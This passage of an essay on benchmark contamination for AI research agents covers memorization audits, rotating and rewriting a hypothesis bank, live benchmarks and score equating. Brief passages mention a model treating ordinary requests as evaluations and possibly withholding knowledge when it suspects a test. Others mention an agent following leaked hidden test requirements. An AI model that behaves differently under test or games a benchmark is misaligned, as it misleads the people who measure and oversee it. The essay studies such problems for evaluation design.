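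This result is expected, because nearly all the papers appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. It supports those dates, but it doesn't show that the same question would expose knowledge of an older paper. ROUGE-L scores also depend on exact wording, so a model could score low and still know a paper's findings.

Mo and colleagues also found that models able to reproduce more of the target papers scored slightly lower on the test with a reading list (a correlation of −0.32). They conclude that memorization gave no measurable advantage. With 21 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. It could also reflect the models' ages, since the oldest model's output overlapped most with the reference lists, apparently because it made up plausible entries.

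In another of their comparisons, which is more useful for a bank, models given only the name of a research field, with no reading list or search tool, wrote hypotheses that scored about as well as those they wrote from the list. General knowledge of the field was enough for that score, even though the models could recite almost nothing from the papers. A designer who tests only for recitation would miss that knowledge.

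*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tests how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a recent paper, and excludes any paper that one of its models could recall from the title alone. It starts from papers published after March 2, 2026, and reports 87 test papers both before and after this screening, so the screening may have removed none. As a further check, Wen, Ma and Liang compared papers from May with papers from as late as September. If the models had memorized some of the older papers, those might have been easier, but they were not significantly so.

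Applying the same rule to the ulcer bank would remove the infection hypothesis and keep grain mold, leaving the bank with its weakest rivals. A designer could instead keep every entry, record which ones the agent recalls, and report the agent's scores on those entries separately from its scores on the rest.

### An audit for a bank

These checks suggest an audit that tests the agent's knowledge of each part of the bank separately, since ordinary preparation can explain why an agent knows the rival hypotheses but not why it knows which ones are on the list. The designer would run the audit on a copy of the agent, with search turned off and no reward for any answer. The designer should do this before the agent trains against the bank and again afterward, because the reward can reveal what the bank contains.

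| Part of the bank | Question for the agent | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | What could cause peptic ulcers? | Answers from other models trained on medical papers |
| List | Which 10 of these 40 published explanations are in the bank? | Chance, which is 2.5 correct out of 10 |
| Published experiment | What dose did the antibiotic trial use, and how many patients did it enroll? | The paper |
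| Verdict | How probable is each explanation, before any experiment? | Equal probabilities |

An agent should do well on the first question, and the designer should worry if it doesn't. The answer also helps the designer interpret later scores. If the agent never mentions painkillers here, it may later fail to test them out of ignorance rather than because of something it learned from the bank.

The question about the list can give the clearest evidence of a leak if the designer drew the list at random. Every set of 10 is then equally likely, so knowing the literature gives no advantage. An agent that guesses will get six or more right only 0.7% of the time.

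Asking for probabilities would pick up partial knowledge. In the method of Wen and colleagues, a model writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model with knowledge of the paper then picks the right answer, and the first model receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer, so less expected answers bring larger penalties. The designer could similarly ask an agent for the probability that each of the 40 explanations is in the bank. An agent with no knowledge of the bank would assign 0.25 to every explanation, for a total penalty of about 32.5 bits. An agent that assigned 0.7 to the ten listed explanations and 0.1 to the others would have a total penalty of only 9.7 bits, even if it could not name the list with confidence.

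The question about the published experiment focuses on details because an agent can't get them by reasoning. Any agent might think of giving antibiotics, but it could hardly work out how many patients a particular trial enrolled. A correct answer suggests that the agent remembers the paper, so the designer should be slow to credit it with inventing the experiment.

The question about the verdict repeats the measurement that Igoe and colleagues made before showing a model any evidence. If the agent assigns infection a high probability, whether from memory or inference, the bank can no longer test whether it finds the cause by experiment.

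### What a negative result leaves open

If the agent recalls nothing from 100 randomly sampled entries, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate of recall is below about 3%, assuming the questions bring out whatever the agent knows.

The second assumption is the doubtful one. A model may give a fact when a question is worded one way but not another, so the designer should ask each question in several ways. An agent may also answer differently if it suspects a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often mistook ordinary requests for evaluations. An agent that did the same might withhold what it knew about a bank, although the post doesn't report that behavior.

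The question about the list can also miss a small leak. If the agent knows two of the ten entries and guesses the other eight, it would get six or more right only about 4% of the time, so a designer who used six as the threshold would almost always miss the leak.

The designer also can't use questions to detect habits that an agent has learned from rewards but can't describe, such as no longer proposing painkiller trials. To find those habits, the designer still needs to compare the experiments the agent proposes on new cases before and after training.

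With search turned off, the audit can't show what the agent would find during a real run, so a clean audit doesn't replace transcript review.

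## Replacing the bank over time

If an audit shows that an agent has seen the bank, the designer can rotate the bank, which means replacing or redrawing it at intervals so that knowledge of an old version loses its value. The designer can redraw the scored list from a fixed pool of published rivals, rewrite the existing entries, or add rivals from papers newer than the agent's knowledge cutoff. Each method protects different parts of the bank.

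| What the agent may know | Redrawing from a pool | Rewriting old entries | Adding rivals from new papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Not protected, but the knowledge does little harm | Not protected | Protected until a later model trains on the papers |
| List | Protected | Not protected | Protected for the new entries |
| Predictions | Not protected | Protected only if the rewriting changes them | Protected for the new entries |
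| Published experiment | Not protected | Protected only if the old experiment no longer works | Protected if nobody had published it by the cutoff |
| Verdict | Not protected | Protected only if the truth changes too, which requires a simulated world | Protected if the question was still open at the cutoff |

Of the three practices, only using new papers helps against both derivative and temporal contamination. It helps less against distributional contamination because, as Angulo and colleagues point out, a new item can still follow an old template. None of the three stops an agent with a search tool from looking up a paper, however recent.

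### Redrawing the list from a fixed pool

Suppose again that the pool holds 40 published explanations for ulcers and the designer draws 10 at random before each test. If an agent has seen an old list and prepared for only those 10 rivals, the next draw will include 2.5 of them on average. There is a 3.5% chance that it will include none.

An agent also can't safely ignore a rival for long. Each draw omits a given rival with probability 0.75, so the chance that it goes unscored for 20 draws is

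0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. Over only five draws the chance is 24%, so a designer who redraws the list once or twice gets much less protection.

Redrawing the selection still works after a leak, unlike keeping it secret. The designer could publish every past list without helping an agent predict the next one. Like a secret list, repeated redraws push the agent to learn all 40 rivals, which does no harm because it still has to design the experiments. If the pool is small, though, the agent might memorize a good experiment for every rival. It would then know something useful about ulcers, but its score would be weak evidence of how it would handle another question.

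During training, redrawing also makes it harder for an agent to infer the list from its rewards. The painkiller trial, which always scores 0 bits against a frozen list without painkillers, scores about 0.21 bits whenever painkillers are among the ten rivals drawn, if the other nine all give the same 0.05 chance of a difference. Its average over many draws is about 0.05 bits, so the agent still has some reason to keep testing painkillers. The designer should use the same draw for all the attempts that training compares. Otherwise, one attempt could outscore another just because its list happened to include the right rival.

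Redrawing does not hide the verdict, because infection remains the cause whichever ten rivals the designer draws. It may even reveal the verdict if the designer scores agents on naming the right cause. Infection then has to appear in every list, and an agent that sees several old lists can look for the rival that is always there. Each of the other 39 rivals has a 9 in 39 chance of appearing in any one list, so after five lists there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them has appeared every time. Scoring expected information gain avoids this problem, because the designer can then leave infection out of some lists.

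### Rewriting old entries

New test questions are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or roughly $270 each. Many evaluators therefore try to make an old test usable again by rewriting it. Sun and colleagues examined 20 ways to do this, from adding typing errors to having a language model write a new question on the same subject.

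They began with 14 models and kept the 10 that showed no contamination on five tests under any of three detection methods. They then contaminated each model on purpose. In the mild version, they trained the model for one pass on the test questions mixed with 20,000 ordinary training examples. In the intensive version, they trained it for three passes on the test questions alone.

Earlier studies had mostly compared overall accuracy before and after rewriting. That can mislead, because a model may get the same number of questions right on both versions but different ones. Sun and colleagues compared the results question by question, using two measures:

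Fidelity = 1 − (share of questions on which rewriting changes a clean model's result)

Resistance = 1 − (share of rewritten questions on which contamination changes the model's result)

A result here is either right or wrong. A good method needs both fidelity and resistance. An unchanged test has a fidelity of 1 by definition, while replacing arithmetic questions with history questions would give high resistance but measure something else. These are some of the results on MMLU, averaged over the ten models.

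| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six changes combined, including new context and extra wrong options | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that asks for analysis of the same subject | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

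Without rewriting, mild contamination changed the model's result on about 12% of the questions. Synonyms made almost no difference, and the six changes combined only reduced the share to about 10%. Writing a new question reduced it to 3%, but a clean model then got a different result from the original on a third of the questions.

The pattern was similar on the other tests. Some heavier rewriting methods gave significantly more resistance than no change on some tests, but none that kept the meaning did so on all of them. RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places, may be an exception. Translating it into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. That fidelity score is weak evidence that the translation kept the meaning, because a clean model probably can't answer most of these questions in either language, which would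 produce high fidelity even if the translation were poor.

Low fidelity means someone has to check the new questions, though it doesn't prove that they are bad. One original question asked for the products of an acid-base reaction, and the rewritten one asked how this reaction compared with others of its kind, which is much harder. In another case, added context limited the question "At what age can you vote?" to the United States, so the original answer was no longer correct.

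A designer could make the same mistake with the ulcer bank. Suppose they make the infection entry look new by limiting it to patients who take painkillers daily. The painkillers could cause new ulcers, so antibiotics might prevent fewer relapses, and the stored relapse probability of 0.1 would then be wrong. If the designer only changes the wording, an agent that remembers the antibiotic trial will still propose it.

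The models in this study had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, and the questions were short and had known answers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a research agent. But the conclusion about wording agrees with Singh's finding that models that had trained on an answer kept most of the benefit when the task was reworded.

Changing an entry's substance can at least show whether an agent is relying on memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites audits in which an agent kept following hidden test requirements after the task had changed to contradict them.

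### Tests that add new questions

Tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge have used newer material for several years. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has 1,000 questions, many based on recent competitions, papers, news articles and datasets. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so replacing them all takes about six months. The maintainers keep the newest questions private for a month.

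White and colleagues report that the ranking of models barely changed over the first two updates, with a correlation above 0.997 between each version and the next, while average scores fell by about 1.2%. Both results are weak evidence about contamination. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000, so successive versions were nearly the same test. The maintainers also choose which tasks to replace partly by how easy they are for models, which would lower scores even if no question had leaked.

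LiveBench was still in use in 2026. *Position* (2026) describes monthly updates and analyzes results for 58 models in seven categories. But an undated project summary, SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, says the most recent public questions date from November 2024. If that is still true, anyone who downloads the test gets questions about two years old.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence of a gap between old and new questions. It collects 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and records the date of each contest. The old problems stay in the benchmark, but an evaluator can choose to test a model only on problems published after its cutoff.

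A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems on LeetCode, a programming site, but almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's scores also dropped on LeetCode problems published after its stated cutoff. Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

Several other models showed no drastic change over the same months, which makes it less likely that the contests had become harder. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, also stayed fairly steady. Leaked LeetCode problems would explain both observations. The monthly figures are rough, however, because each is based on an average of only about 18 LeetCode problems (235 over 13 months).

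The difference between the two sites suggests that a problem's age matters less than how widely people have discussed it. White and colleagues cite earlier research on problems from a third site, Codeforces, where models did better on older problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. The infection hypothesis would have the same disadvantage compared with an equally old but obscure rival.

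LiveCodeBench has since grown to 1,055 problems, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page doesn't list it as saturated, meaning models have not yet reached the top of the scale. According to systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release of its programming problems was still the latest public version on July 10, 2026. Dating the problems helps when testing a model only if some problems are newer than the model's cutoff, so the maintainers have to add problems as fast as developers move their models' cutoffs forward.

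Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, argue that a recently published question may still depend on old knowledge. Their program searches Wikidata, a public database, for facts that changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then writes a question about each change and attaches a Wikipedia article, revised after the change, that contains the answer. People who checked samples of the questions found at least 96.7% of the answers correct.

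Most of the 12 models Wu and colleagues tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. In a multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to contamination of the older questions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the attached article gave the answer in every case. The model's memory matched the article for older facts but may have contradicted it for newer ones. The gap therefore reflects both how much memory helped before the cutoff and how much it hurt afterward.

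This would matter for a research agent too. If a new paper overturned the accepted cause of a disease, an agent might do badly because it kept relying on the old explanation. A test designer might want to measure that, but it is different from being bad at designing experiments.

The published AntiLeakBench results cover facts only up to August 2024, so they are of little use for testing 2026 models, but anyone can rerun the program on a newer copy of Wikidata without writing questions by hand. The same method wouldn't work for a bank of rival hypotheses, because no database records when each scientific explanation appeared and what it predicts. LiveMathematicianBench is closer to what a designer would need. It creates multiple-choice questions each month from new mathematics papers, and its website was last updated in March 2026.

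### Where the new rivals would come from

If a designer replaced a sixth of a ten-entry ulcer bank every month, as LiveBench does with its questions, the bank would need one or two new explanations for ulcers each month. Few scientific questions gain that many in a year. The designer could cover many questions and add rivals wherever a debate is active, but fast-moving fields would then make up more and more of the bank. The newest rivals have also faced the least criticism, so more of them are likely to be weak.

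Adding one rival to an old list also leaves most of the old answers valuable. If the designer adds a fourth, equally likely rival to acid, stress and infection, and the chance of relapse under the new rival is also 0.8, the antibiotic trial's score falls only from 0.35 to 0.30 bits, so an agent that remembers the trial loses very little.

The designer can correct this by scoring an experiment only on how well it separates the new rival from the three old ones taken together. For the antibiotic trial, the average relapse chance is 0.57 under the old rivals and 0.8 under the new one, so the trial scores only 0.03 bits. To score well, the agent has to find an experiment that tests the new explanation.

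### Whether a rival is really new to the agent

To choose papers newer than an agent's training data, the designer has to know the data's cutoff date. Developers report their own cutoffs, and some don't publish any. Jain and colleagues use the model's release date when they have no cutoff, which is safer but leaves fewer problems to test.

The stated cutoff can also be too late or too early. Wu and colleagues found that some models' scores began to fall before their stated cutoffs, probably because articles about an event continue to accumulate long after it happens. An agent may therefore know less about the last few months than its cutoff suggests, which doesn't weaken the bank as a test. A stated cutoff that is too early is more dangerous. This can happen, for example, when a developer updates the model with newer documents but keeps the old date. The designer can allow a margin of several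 months after the stated cutoff, but this makes new rivals even scarcer.

To compare agents with different cutoffs, the designer should use only rivals that are new to all of them. Jain and colleagues did this by excluding problems from before September 2023, which reduced their set from 511 problems to 349. Each model with a later cutoff reduces the number again. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that people quickly copy new tests into repositories, forum discussions and other datasets, so a rival that is new to this year's agent will probably be familiar to next year's.

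Even a paper published after the true cutoff may describe something that earlier work had made easy to guess, as with Penadés's finding about phage tails. Wu and colleagues can check whether a footballer has changed clubs, but there is no similar way to check whether earlier papers already implied an idea.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models descriptions of two methods from machine-learning papers, with the results removed, and asked which had performed better on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 chose correctly 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on other pairs of methods, reached 77.1% on the 869 test pairs. Some of this accuracy could come from memory, because the papers may have been in the models' training data. But it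 suggests that a designer shouldn't assume an agent has no idea how a new experiment will turn out.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that a test that keeps changing gives researchers no consistent baseline for measuring progress. If one agent averages 0.30 bits on the spring version of a bank and its successor averages 0.36 on the autumn version, the successor may be better or the autumn rivals may be easier to separate. LiveBench partly addresses this problem. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that the questions and grading rules are fixed within each release, so scores from the same release are comparable.

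The simplest solution for a redrawn list is to give every agent the same 20 draws. When the entries themselves change, the designer can run the old agent on the new version. LiveBench's maintainers keep 40 to 50 models on their leaderboard and run them on about 200 new questions each month. Rerunning an old agent is impossible if a company has withdrawn the model it uses.

Exam boards have a similar problem when they set a different exam each year. One solution is to repeat some questions, called anchor items, use them to estimate how much harder or easier the new exam is, and adjust the scores to account for the difference. This is called statistical equating.

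Suppose a bank covers 100 scientific questions, and an agent passes a question if its experiment scores above a set number of bits. The designer keeps 50 questions as anchors and replaces the other 50.

| | Anchors passed | Other questions passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, old version | 25 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 51 |
| New agent, new version | 30 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 57 |
| New agent, estimated for the old version | 30 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 61 |

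The new agent passed five more anchors than the old one. If it would also have passed five more of the retired questions, it would have scored 61 on the old version. The estimated improvement is therefore 10 points, rather than the 6-point difference between the raw totals, and the new questions appear somewhat harder than those they replaced.

Anchors are only a partial solution because the designer hasn't changed them, which makes them the questions most likely to have leaked. If the new agent passed those five extra anchors only because it had seen them before, the calculated improvement of 10 points would be false. The designer can reduce this risk by keeping the anchors private and using each one for only two versions. Chance is also a problem, since two equally good agents could easily differ by five questions out of 50.

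Equating also requires the two versions to measure the same skill. No adjustment can make scores comparable if the old version rewarded designing experiments and the new one mostly rewards knowing about recent papers.

### What a frozen bank loses when it changes

Freezing the bank ensured that every agent faced the same rivals and that no agent could change them. Random redraws from a frozen pool largely preserve both conditions, as long as every agent gets the same draws. Rewriting or adding entries puts both conditions at risk, because someone has to decide what to change and may already have seen the agents' scores. A developer could drop the rivals that its agent found difficult and call this routine maintenance. The bank would then contain weak rivals again, chosen by the developer instead of the agent.

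An agent could also influence the bank through the literature. Research agents already write papers, and a designer who adds rivals from new papers might include one that the agent under test had proposed. The agent would then know that rival very well, and nobody independent of the agent would have judged it worth testing.

A designer can limit these problems by freezing the rule for changing the bank instead of the bank itself. Before seeing any scores, the designer would decide which journals to use, which dates to cover, how many entries to replace and how to exclude papers written by research agents. Keeping every old version of the bank would let others repeat an earlier test.

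Anyone who publishes a score should also state which version of the bank produced it. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form with a similar field, for whether the designer has regenerated the test. In every group of documents they audited, fewer than a quarter included this information.
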